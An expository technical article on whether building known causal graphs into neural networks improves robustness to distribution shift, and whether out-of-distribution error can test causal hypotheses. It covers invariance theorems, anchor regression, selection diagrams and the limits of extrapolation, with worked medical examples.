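# Known causal graphs and the robustness of neural networks to distribution shift: what testing causal hypotheses can and cannot show

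## Distribution shift, causal graphs and the case for combining them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train one to predict whether a patient has a disease, for example, engineers gather past cases with known answers and adjust those numbers until the average error on the cases is small. The recorded inputs are called features, and the quantity to predict is called the target. This ordinary kind of training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and its mathematical guarantees cover only new cases from the same source. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, trace those guarantees to the assumption that training cases and future cases are independent draws from a single probability distribution.

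Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model's training data comes from and the distribution of the data it is tested or used on. For example, a hospital's data can shift when it buys new monitors or its patients grow older. A network can then have a low in-distribution error (error on fresh data drawn from the training distribution) but a high out-of-distribution error (error on data from the shifted distribution).

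Two proposals connect this problem to causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables directly cause which others. The first is to build a known causal graph into the network or its training, in the hope of lowering out-of-distribution error. The second is to treat a low out-of-distribution error as a sign that a hypothesised graph is right.

### A symptom that stops tracking the disease

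*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a risk factor, a disease and a symptom. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer often causes marked weight loss. Both features correlate with the disease in past records, so ERM will use both, without distinguishing a cause of the target from an effect of it (an anti-causal feature). Suppose the health service has been screening people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and then extends screening to other ages and to people who never smoked. Doctors catch more cancers early, before the patient has lost much weight. Smoking damages lungs as it did before, but weight loss has become less common among people with cancer.

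In an invented example, 10% of a group of smokers have lung cancer. In the training records, 50% of those with cancer have lost weight, compared with 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a smoker with weight loss has a 36% chance of cancer and a smoker without it has a 6% chance. A well-trained network with both inputs (an all-feature predictor) will output roughly those numbers. After the screening change, only 20% of the cancer patients have lost weight, so the correct figures become 18% and 9%, but the network still outputs 36% and 6%. A causal predictor, which uses only the target's direct causes, would output 10% for every smoker in the group, both before and after the change.

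The causal predictor is less accurate than the all-feature predictor on the training distribution. After the shift, its outputs are closer to the true risks, measured by average squared distance, but this depends on the size of the shift. If weight loss among cancer patients had fallen only from 50% to 40%, the all-feature predictor would still be more accurate.

Weight loss is a spurious correlation here, meaning a dependence between a feature and the target that holds in training but can change without any change in how the target comes about. Such a link need not be accidental, since cancer does cause weight loss.

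Real symptoms can change this much. Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2022), in *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, compared 4,990 vaccinated people in the UK who had COVID-19 while the Delta variant was dominant with 4,990 matched people from the Omicron period. Loss of smell fell from 52.7% to 16.7%, and sore throat rose from 60.8% to 70.5%. A predictor that relies on smell therefore performs worse. Hunter, Zola and colleagues (2024), in *Using SCENTinel® to predict SARS-CoV-2 infection*, gave a quick smell test to people arriving at COVID testing clinics in Illinois. The test flagged 32% of the infected under Delta and 3% under Omicron. Fewer than 130 participants in the whole study had the virus, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction of the change agrees with the UK data. *Changes in symptoms and characteristics of COVID-19 patients across different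 variants*, which used logistic regression and neural networks, lists impaired taste or smell among the significant predictors of infection for Alpha and Delta but not for Omicron.

A model can also misjudge a risk factor. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a model for pneumonia patients in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The correlation came from the hospital's policy on intensive care for asthmatic patients. The designers wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit, but its prediction was dangerously wrong for people not yet in hospital.

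### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's parents are its direct causes. In the cancer example the graph is

smoking → lung cancer → weight loss

so lung cancer has one parent, smoking, and smoking has none.

A structural causal model adds functions to the graph. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each variable as an assignment:

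Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here fᵢ is a fixed function, and the noise Uᵢ represents everything else that affects Xᵢ. The noise terms of different variables are assumed to be independent of one another. Together, fᵢ and Uᵢ make up the mechanism of Xᵢ. The sign ":=" marks the direction of causation. Smoking and chance determine whether a person gets cancer, and an equation rearranged to give smoking from cancer would not describe a real process.

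An intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms alone. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a set value, whatever values its parents take. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, as the wider screening programme does for weight loss. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate why correlations cannot predict the result of an intervention with an example of two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B shares a common cause with it. Knocking out A changes the trait and knocking out B does not, even though both genes are equally useful for predicting the trait when nobody intervenes.

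An unrecorded common cause of two recorded variables is called a hidden confounder. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) describes a hospital that screens for meningitis. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. When the records omit smoking, beta blockers and meningitis are correlated although neither causes the other, and the strength of the correlation varies with each hospital's prescribing habits.

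Graphs also carry information about probabilities, through the notion of conditional independence. Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C). In words, for someone who already has the value of C, A contains no further information about B. In the cancer graph, smoking and weight loss are correlated across the population, but among people with the same cancer status they are independent, because smoking affects weight only through cancer. The general rule is that every variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables it does not affect, directly or indirectly) given its parents. It holds when the graph has no cycles and there are no hidden confounders, and it is equivalent to the causal factorisation:

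P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The probability of a complete record is thus a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable given its direct causes alone. For the cancer example:

P(smoking, cancer, weight loss) = P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(weight loss | cancer)

Each factor corresponds to one mechanism, so the new screening policy changes only the last factor. Other factorisations are equally valid as probability theory. For example, P(weight loss) × P(cancer | weight loss) × P(smoking | cancer) gives the same number for every record, but the screening policy changes its first two factors.

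The same reasoning explains why the all-feature predictor fails. For a given patient, the probability of cancer given smoking and weight loss is proportional to P(cancer | smoking) × P(weight loss | cancer). The screening policy changes the second term. The causal predictor uses only the first, which the policy does not affect.

### The robustness argument

The case for building the graph into a network has three premises and a conclusion.

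1. Mechanisms change separately. A distribution shift replaces some of the factors in the causal factorisation and leaves the rest as they were, including the target's own.
2. The causal graph identifies the inputs of each mechanism.
3. A network that receives only the target's parents as inputs cannot learn the target's correlations with other variables.
4. Therefore, when those other correlations break, the network's error should hold up.

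Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) argued in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* that networks fail on manipulated inputs because they lack a causal understanding of how the data arose.

The idea that mechanisms change separately is an assumption about the world, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They motivate it with an example about weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. The spread of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs too, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries because the physics is the same. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf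 (2022) note in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, learning under arbitrary changes is impossible.

Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, separately assume that the target's own mechanism stays the same. New screening rules satisfy this assumption, but a change in what cigarettes contain would not, because it would alter how smoking produces cancer. The causal predictor would then go wrong along with every other predictor.

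Premise 2 depends on the graph being correct, and Butler and colleagues warn that graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete. Hidden confounders can undermine the premise even when every arrow between the recorded variables is right. Butler and colleagues give occupational hazards as an example of a confounder of smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that smokers in the training region tended to work in dusty trades, and that nobody recorded occupation. Part of the correlation between smoking and cancer would then come from the dust, and a network with smoking as its only input would learn that part too. In a region where office workers smoke as much as people in dusty trades, the network would overestimate smokers' risk of cancer. More generally, Müller and colleagues state that if a hidden confounder links the parents to the target, and the distribution of the parents varies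 between environments, the relation between parents and target need not be stable.

Restricting the inputs is easy in practice when the causal graph is known. Müller and colleagues observe that one would then simply regress the target on its parents. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) do this for every variable at once. They give each variable its own small network and use a mask of ones and zeros to block all inputs except the variable's parents. In *Causal Structural Hypothesis Testing and Data Generation Models*, Jiang, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2022) emphasize the arrows that a graph lacks. A missing arrow stops information from flowing between two variables, which makes the network less likely to pick up a spurious connection.

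A network that uses only the target's parents loses some useful information, because some effects of the target are also stable. Müller and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement of the target, which a predictor should include as long as the measuring device works identically everywhere. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this loss by using the graph differently. They keep the effects as inputs, train a network to model how the target and other causes produce them, and then infer the target with Bayes' rule. The argument therefore supports using only the parents as a safe choice, but leaves open whether it is the most accurate one for a given shift.

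### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The argument above supports the claim that building a correct causal graph into a network improves its predictions under distribution shift (the robustness claim). A separate claim is that if a network built on a hypothesised graph predicts better under shift, that is evidence that the graph is correct (the graph-testing claim). Jiang and colleagues move from the first claim to the second within a single section. They compare networks that have the true graph with networks that have none, then propose using out-of-distribution error as a proxy for closeness to the true graph. Their testing method, CSHTEST, is based on this proxy.

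The step needs its own argument, as the cancer example shows. One wrong graph has the arrow from smoking to cancer but lacks the one from cancer to weight loss. It gives smoking as the only input for predicting cancer, just as the true graph does, so predictors based on the two graphs have the same error under any shift. Another wrong graph has weight loss as a cause of cancer. It gives both smoking and weight loss as inputs, and a predictor based on it would have lower error than one based on the true graph under the mild version of the shift, from 50% to 40%.

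Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, so testing those independences cannot tell them apart, no matter how much data we have from one unshifted distribution. For example, the chain from smoking through cancer to weight loss is equivalent to the same chain with both arrows reversed, and to a graph in which cancer causes both smoking and weight loss. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders at which arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Recent texts such as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) call the undirected links the skeleton and these colliders the v-structures.

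Shifted data can also help show which way the arrows in a graph point. The screening policy changes one factor of the true chain but two factors of the reversed one, and Perry and colleagues use differences of this kind to learn the direction of arrows. This partly supports the graph-testing claim, provided that shifts change few mechanisms.

The two claims need different evidence. Testing the robustness claim requires comparing networks with and without a correct graph. Researchers can prove when the graph must help, for instance by bounding the worst-case error over a family of shifts, and can check this in simulations where they have drawn the graph themselves. Benchmarks with planted spurious correlations test whether the advantage carries over to images and text, and real data with natural shifts test whether it matters in use. Testing the graph-testing claim requires comparing right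 and wrong graphs. Simulations allow this because the true graph is known. Statistical tests of single arrows with a controlled rate of false alarms, such as the one in *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026), can also provide evidence, as can interventions on the actual system. Results on equivalence establish limits on what any such comparison can decide. On real data, where the true graph is unknown, a lower error is more direct evidence that the model is useful than that its arrows are correct.

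## What theory guarantees when the graph is right

The main theoretical support for the robustness claim is a theorem. If the target's mechanism stays fixed while every other mechanism may change by any amount, no predictor built on the recorded features has a smaller worst-case error than the causal predictor. Statisticians call such a predictor minimax. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a version of the theorem in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the underlying idea, from 1943, that the relation between a variable and its causes survives changes elsewhere in the system.

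### A worked example

Take a target Y with one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

X₁ := a standard normal variable
Y := X₁ + U
X₂ := bY + V

U and V are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b is the strength of the effect and equals 1 in training. "Error" means the average squared difference between prediction and target.

The causal predictor is X₁ itself. It misses Y by exactly U, so its error is 1 for every value of b.

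The all-feature predictor uses both X₁ and X₂. Given X₁, Y has mean X₁ and variance 1. In training, X₂ is Y plus noise that also has variance 1. The best estimate therefore weights X₁ and X₂ equally, which gives (X₁ + X₂)/2. It misses Y by (U − V)/2, so its training error is 0.5, half that of the causal predictor.

Now let b change at test time while the predictor stays as it was. Substituting the equations for Y and X₂ gives

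Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = ½[(1 − b)X₁ + (2 − b)U − V]

The three terms are independent and each variable has variance 1, so

error = [(1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + 1] / 4

The error is 1.5 at b = 0, where X₂ has become pure noise, and 3.5 at b = −1, where the effect has reversed. A moderately stronger effect lowers the error, to 0.375 at b = 1.5. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives b² − 3b + 1 = 0, with solutions of about 0.38 and 2.62. The causal predictor, which drops X₂, has the lower error only outside that interval, when the effect has lost more than 60% of its strength or grown to more than two and a half times its original strength.

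If b can take any value, the all-feature predictor and every other linear predictor that gives X₂ nonzero weight have no upper limit on their error, because it grows with b², while the causal predictor's error stays at 1.

The shifts need not even be that extreme. At b = 0 the feature X₂ is useless, and no predictor can have an error below 1. The causal predictor's error never exceeds 1, so it is minimax whenever b = 0 is among the possible shifts, even if b always stays between 0 and 1. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, proved a general result of this kind for models with hidden confounders. The true causal function is minimax if at least one possible intervention makes the features independent of the confounders.

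### The proof and its assumptions

The general proof uses the same case, in which the other features become useless. For any distribution Q that the shifts allow, we can construct a scrambled version that keeps the parents and the target as they are but shuffles the other features among the cases, making them independent of the parents and the target. No rival predictor can have lower error than the causal predictor on the scrambled data, because the extra features there are noise. The causal predictor has the same error on the scrambled data as on Q, because it does not use the shuffled features. So for any rival and any Q, there is some allowed distribution on which the rival's error is at least as large as the causal predictor's error on Q.

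Each assumption has a job in this argument.

- The target's mechanism is the same in testing as in training. Otherwise the average target value that the predictor learned for given parents would be wrong at test time. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot confirm this assumption, since it concerns the test distribution.
- No hidden confounder links the parents to the target. A fixed mechanism then implies a fixed distribution of the target given its parents, which is what the proof uses. Bühlmann states this as a requirement that the target's noise be independent of the parents and have the same distribution in every environment.
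- The scrambled distribution is among the possible shifts. If b could never fall below 0.5 in the example, nobody could build it, and a better predictor than the causal one would exist.
- Errors count by their squares. The average target value given the inputs is the best prediction under squared error, and the comparison on scrambled data relies on that. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, extend the theorem to other measures of error and to noise that does not simply add to the signal.
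- The graph gives the right parents, and the relation between parents and target is known exactly. A real network has to estimate that relation from a limited number of cases, which can cost it the advantage.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also assume in their basic version that the target depends linearly on its parents, so a straight line fitted on part of the range extends to the rest. Their general version drops linearity but keeps technical conditions such as finite variances and continuous predictors.

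### Typical shifts

A worst-case guarantee does not establish which predictor does better in most hospitals. Suppose that b varies across hospitals with mean 1, its training value, and variance s². Averaging the error formula over hospitals gives 0.5 + 0.5s² for the all-feature predictor, so it beats the causal predictor on average whenever s is below 1. Even then, the symptom can be twice as strong as in training at some hospitals and almost absent at others.

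Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a closely related model with several training environments. When the strength of the effect varies around zero, regression on all features in the pooled data is never better on average than regression on the causes. When it varies around another value, regression on the causes is guaranteed to do better only if the spread is large enough. This is a reasonable guide to when to expect a benefit, though the model is simple.

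They also tried a related method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 samples in which experimenters had deleted one gene. The task was to predict one gene's activity from up to ten others, in a held-out sample where one of those predictors was the deleted gene. Ordinary pooled regression did well in the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target. In 269 problems where it was not, pooled regression made more severe mistakes than a regression restricted to features whose relation to the target had looked stable in training. Deleting a gene is a drastic intervention, so the theorem fits this setting well. On a dataset about schools, the same method did no better than pooling, and the researchers suspected that the schools were too similar. The section on natural shifts covers tests on 16 real tabular tasks, which show more broadly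 how often real shifts are large enough to matter.

### Anchor regression for bounded shifts

When the size of the shifts has a known limit, a predictor between the causal and all-feature predictors can be the best choice. Suppose in the worked example that b stays between 0.5 and 2.5. The predictor 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₂ then has a worst-case error of 0.8, against 0.875 for the all-feature predictor and 1 for the causal one. No predictor can have a lower worst-case error, because 0.8 is the smallest achievable error at b = 0.5 even if b is known. Its training error is 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the all-feature predictor.

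Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned this compromise into a general method for linear models. It needs an anchor: a recorded variable A that affects the system but that nothing in the system affects, such as the laboratory batch a sample came from. The method splits the prediction error into a part that A predicts linearly and a remainder, then chooses coefficients that minimise

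average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by A)²

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. A larger γ gives more weight to errors that differ systematically between batches. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the quantity equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which A already moves the variables, with a squared size of up to γ times what the training data contains. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how large a shift to prepare for.

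Their main example has a hidden confounder H:

X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. X is the only parent of Y, and its true coefficient is 1. Ordinary least squares gives 1.67, because it attributes part of H's influence to X. Recovering the true coefficient takes the anchor, which in this example affects Y only through X. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. At test time something shifts X by a constant amount, and the equations imply these errors:

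| Predictor | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| True causal coefficient | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee for anchor regression covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal coefficient predicts better than least squares once the shift exceeds 2, but it predicts better than anchor regression only once the shift exceeds about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that exact protection against unlimited shifts is often too conservative for prediction.

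The causal coefficient can also have higher errors than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. This happened in their variant where the hidden confounder shifts instead of X, because the true coefficient, 1, protects only against interventions on X.

Using a bounded family of shifts requires guessing the bound. Christiansen and colleagues proved that a predictor tuned to one family of shifts is at least as good, in the worst case, as the causal function on any smaller family within it. If the real shifts fall outside the chosen family, the predictor can do worse than the causal function. A cautious engineer who doesn't know how large the shifts will be therefore has a reason to prefer the causal function.

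*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a recorded anchor and a linear causal model. Its method compares the variances and covariances of the variables across two training environments. A single parameter again sets how far beyond the observed differences the protection extends. The predictor has a worst-case guarantee even if the data has no causal interpretation, but its coefficients are causal only under further invariance conditions. Some robustness is therefore available without a graph, so a known graph is useful for this purpose only if it adds to that robustness.

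### Knowing which mechanisms shift

A graph can record which mechanisms will change. Suppose in the worked example that b stays at 1 and only the distribution of X₁ changes. The all-feature predictor misses the target by (U − V)/2, which does not contain X₁, so its error is 0.5 however far X₁ moves. Dropping X₂ would double the error without making the predictor more robust to this shift. A symptom whose mechanism does not shift can therefore safely stay in the model, like the noisy measurement in the previous section.

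A symptom can become an unreliable predictor when it has other causes. If diet also affects weight loss, and diets change, then a given weight loss will indicate the disease more or less strongly than before, even though the mechanism that produces weight loss has stayed the same. Including diet as an input alongside weight loss solves this problem. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make the general point that a stable set of inputs may contain an effect of the target, but may then also need that effect's other parents.

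Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which a classifier that uses a symptom of the target does much better than one that uses only its causes. The target depends on ten binary causes, plus noise that flips it 20% of the time. A feature W carries information about that noise, but its mechanism changes sharply in the test environment. Another feature, Z, copies the target 90% of the time and W otherwise. A classifier that uses the causes and W has errors of 1% and 4% in the two training environments and 49% in the test environment. The causal predictor has an error of 20% in all three. A classifier that outputs Z has errors of 3%, 5% and 4% in the same environments. The shift still affects Z through W, but only slightly.

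The standard notation for such knowledge is the selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes, usually drawn as squares, that point to variables whose mechanisms may differ between environments. The strong assumptions are about the variables without squares, whose mechanisms must be the same in every environment. A predictor is stable if the target is independent of all the square nodes given the predictor's inputs, and anyone can check this from the diagram before collecting data.

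Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed these diagrams for a problem they call transportability. Researchers have measured the effect of a treatment by experiment in one population and want to know it in another, where they can only observe. Suppose the two populations differ only in their age distributions. The researchers can then take the effect at each age from the experiment and average it using the new population's ages:

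P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), age) × P*(age)

The star marks the new population, do(x) marks a hard intervention that sets the treatment to x, and the sum runs over ages. Now suppose that nobody recorded age, only a characteristic that varies with it, and that the populations have the same age distribution but differ in how the characteristic depends on age. The effect then carries over unchanged, so reweighting by the characteristic would be a mistake. The recorded data could look alike in both situations, so the choice of formula depends on the diagram. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a formal test based on Pearl's rules for manipulating expressions that contain "do", and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical criterion for arbitrary diagrams.

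### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, applied selection diagrams to prediction when no data from the new environment is available. In their example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the diagram has a square node pointing to aspirin.

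Choosing a subset of the features does not work here. Aspirin use is an unreliable clue to smoking, just as beta blockers were an unreliable clue in the meningitis example. Chest pain alone is also unreliable, because its frequency depends on how many patients take aspirin. The only stable subset is the empty one, and a model that uses no features assigns every patient the same risk.

Graph surgery instead predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use by direct intervention. This deletes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from the square node, and leaves

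P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The prescribing policy does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain; with aspirin, 40% and 5% do. The calculated risk of cancer for a patient with chest pain is then 40% without aspirin and 47% with it. Aspirin use still helps to interpret the pain, but it is no longer treated as evidence of smoking.

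Hidden variables sometimes make the required quantity impossible to compute from the training data. The algorithm of Subbaswamy and colleagues searches over sets of features for a version it can compute, and they proved that it finds one whenever one exists. In their simulations, ordinary least squares had the lowest error near the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away. The surgery estimator's error stayed stable and was lower than that of the constant prediction. It also stayed stable when the target's own mechanism shifted, because P(pain | cancer, aspirin) had not changed.

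Their test on real data gives weaker support. They predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather using a graph they had proposed themselves, holding out one season at a time in each of two years. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight cases. But in the third season of the second year, its error was 54.8, the highest of any method in any case, compared with 47.7 for ordinary least squares. That is a poor result for a method meant to limit worst-case error. The proposed graph may be wrong, or the seasonal shifts may have been too mild for stability to improve accuracy.

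Even with a correct graph, a predictor that uses all the stable information may not be minimax, meaning it may not have the lowest worst-case error across environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that surgery is the best of the relations that carry over directly to every environment, but their proof that it is minimax among all predictors requires additional conditions. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a graphical condition under which using the whole stable set of features is optimal, and a counterexample in which the condition fails and a smaller set does better.

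### Partial transportability

The diagram and the training data may limit a predictor's error in the new environment to a range, even though they often do not determine it exactly. In the previous section's cancer example, 10% of smokers have cancer, and the all-feature predictor outputs a risk of 36% for smokers with weight loss and 6% for the rest. If the mechanism behind weight loss may change in any way, the predictor's average squared error can be anything from 0.04 to 0.20. The error is lowest if everyone with cancer loses weight and nobody else does, and highest if the reverse happens. If we also know that the rate of weight loss among people without cancer will stay at 10%, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.10. The causal predictor's error is 0.09 in every case.

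Jalaldoust and colleagues use the term "partial transportability" for the task of finding the largest error consistent with the training data and the selection diagram. This is difficult because infinitely many causal models fit both. For discrete variables, they use canonical models, which replace all the hidden influences on a variable with one hidden variable that selects a function. If X and Y are binary and X is the only recorded parent of Y, there are four possible functions for Y: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. With the two values of X, this makes eight combinations, so a list of eight probabilities can describe any possible model. Where two environments share a mechanism in the diagram, the corresponding probabilities must be equal. A computer can then search the remaining possibilities for the one with the highest error.

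For larger problems, they replace the lists of probabilities with neural networks that share parameters wherever environments share a mechanism, and search by gradient descent. They also propose an iterative method that searches for the predictor with the lowest such bound. In the cancer example, the rate of weight loss is fixed at 10% among people without cancer but can vary among people with it, and the predictor with the lowest bound is the causal one. One possible shift lowers the rate to 10% among cancer patients too, so that weight loss carries no information about cancer and no predictor can have an error below 0.09.

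## Where theory promises no gain: unseen values, a changed target and few samples

The minimax theorem assumes that the relation between the target and its parents is known and fixed. Even with a correct graph, a trained network can predict poorly when the parents take values absent from the training data, or when the target's mechanism changes. A few labelled cases from the new distribution can help only if they are enough to tell good predictors from bad ones.

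### Values outside the training range

A causal graph lists the inputs of each mechanism but not the function that turns them into an output. Suppose a target Y has a single parent X, and X lies between 1 and 2 in the training data. The graph X → Y is correct whether the function is X² or 4^(X−1). These two functions are equal at both ends of the training range and differ by less than 0.27 in between, but at X = 10 they are 100 and 262,144.

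Christiansen and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the causal function may be any continuous function, and shifts can move the features outside the training range. Then for any predictor and any number c, some causal model fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case error at least c above the best achievable. This is true even if the training data determines the causal function exactly within the range, because a continuous function with fixed values there can still take very different values outside it.

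Validation on held-out cases from the training range does not solve the problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) considers two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference on the training range is ε, and n observations with noise of standard deviation σ. In the harder of the two cases, any test picks the right candidate with probability at most Φ(√n ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and 400 observations, this limit is 54%. With 40,000 observations it rises to 84%, but other pairs of functions agree more closely on the training range.

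Aguilar and colleagues also trained a network on sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested it from π to 3π. Relative to the average size of the target, its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. An identical network given sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both regions. Both networks used the correct parent, so the improvement came from the information that the function is periodic, which no causal graph contains.

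A network given good features can still fail on values outside its training range. In one test, models learned the function x² from inputs between 1 and 2 and were tested on inputs between 2 and 10. An ordinary network had an error of 85.1%. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of both variables had an error of 3.2%, because x² is exactly a straight line in those coordinates. A network trained on the same logarithms still had an error of 83.3%, since nothing made it continue the line beyond the training range.

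Some tests of causal graphs use a quantile split, which holds out all rows above or below a chosen quantile of one variable. A network with the right inputs can fail on the held-out rows simply because it extrapolates poorly beyond the training range.

### How networks extrapolate

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, beyond the training data, the predictions of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their experiments with other depths and widths, this happened almost immediately outside the training range, and straight lines fitted to the predictions there always had an R² above 0.99. The networks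 therefore extrapolated badly when the true function was quadratic, a cosine or a square root.

These networks can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only with suitable training data. Xu and colleagues proved that data covering every direction from the origin is enough. When they restricted some features to positive values, or held one feature constant, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest that this is one reason spurious correlations do harm. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, for example, some combinations of features are missing. A causal predictor can have the same problem with its own inputs. If two parents of the target always rise and fall together in training, deleting the other features does not supply the missing combinations.

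According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a ReLU network can extrapolate exactly only if the true function is piecewise linear and all its kinks lie inside the training range. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found quadratic behaviour for inputs near the origin. Whether predictions approach a constant or follow a straight line depends on the network and its training, not on the arrows in the causal graph.

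### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The simplest remedy is to collect training data varied enough to cover the values the parents will take, since a better graph cannot provide that coverage. Christiansen and colleagues proved that, with such data, knowing the causal function on the training range is sufficient for a wide class of interventions on the features, even if the function is nonlinear.

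If the test values lie outside the training range, the engineer needs an assumption about the function. The engineer could assume that it is a weighted sum of known functions, such as x and x², so that its values within the range determine the weights, or that it continues in a straight line from the edge of the data.

A weaker assumption is that the slope never exceeds some number K. Two such functions that agree at the edge of the data can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. Without hidden confounding, the predictor's worst-case squared error then exceeds the best possible by at most 4K²δ². With K = 1, the bound is 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 and 4 at a distance of 1, so it is useful only close to the training range.

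Even a linear causal function may not guarantee generalization if the shift comes from an anchor, a variable upstream of the features. Suppose the anchor moves outside its training range, its effect on the features may be any continuous function, and a hidden confounder links the features to the target. Christiansen and colleagues proved that every predictor other than the causal function can then have an arbitrarily large worst-case error. This limits how far anchor regression can extend to nonlinear systems.

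The way noise enters can also help. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compared two models:

Y = g(X) + noise
Y = g(X + noise)

When noise is added after the function is applied, a case with X = 2 contains information only about g(2). When noise is added to X first, the same case with noise of 0.5 has the target value g(2.5). If the training data end at X = 2, this target value contains information about g beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen proved that this makes extrapolation possible if g is strictly increasing or decreasing. Their method trains a network to model the whole distribution of Y for each X, because the average alone would lose this information. More noise helps because it reaches further beyond the data. With noise added after the function, extrapolation needs a much stronger assumption, such as linearity.

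They tested the method on real datasets and concluded that noise before the function is a reasonable model for many of them. Both models have the same causal graph, X → Y, so we cannot tell from the graph which one applies.

A parent may also be missing from the training data altogether. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, give the example of a hospital that records lifestyle, blood tests and disease, and a research laboratory that records blood tests and genes but not disease. They proved that the hospital's predictor does not determine the right predictor for the laboratory, even if both causes and their graph are known. If the noise is additive, the hospital's prediction errors contain some information about the effect of the unrecorded genes, and Guo and colleagues built a predictor that uses it.

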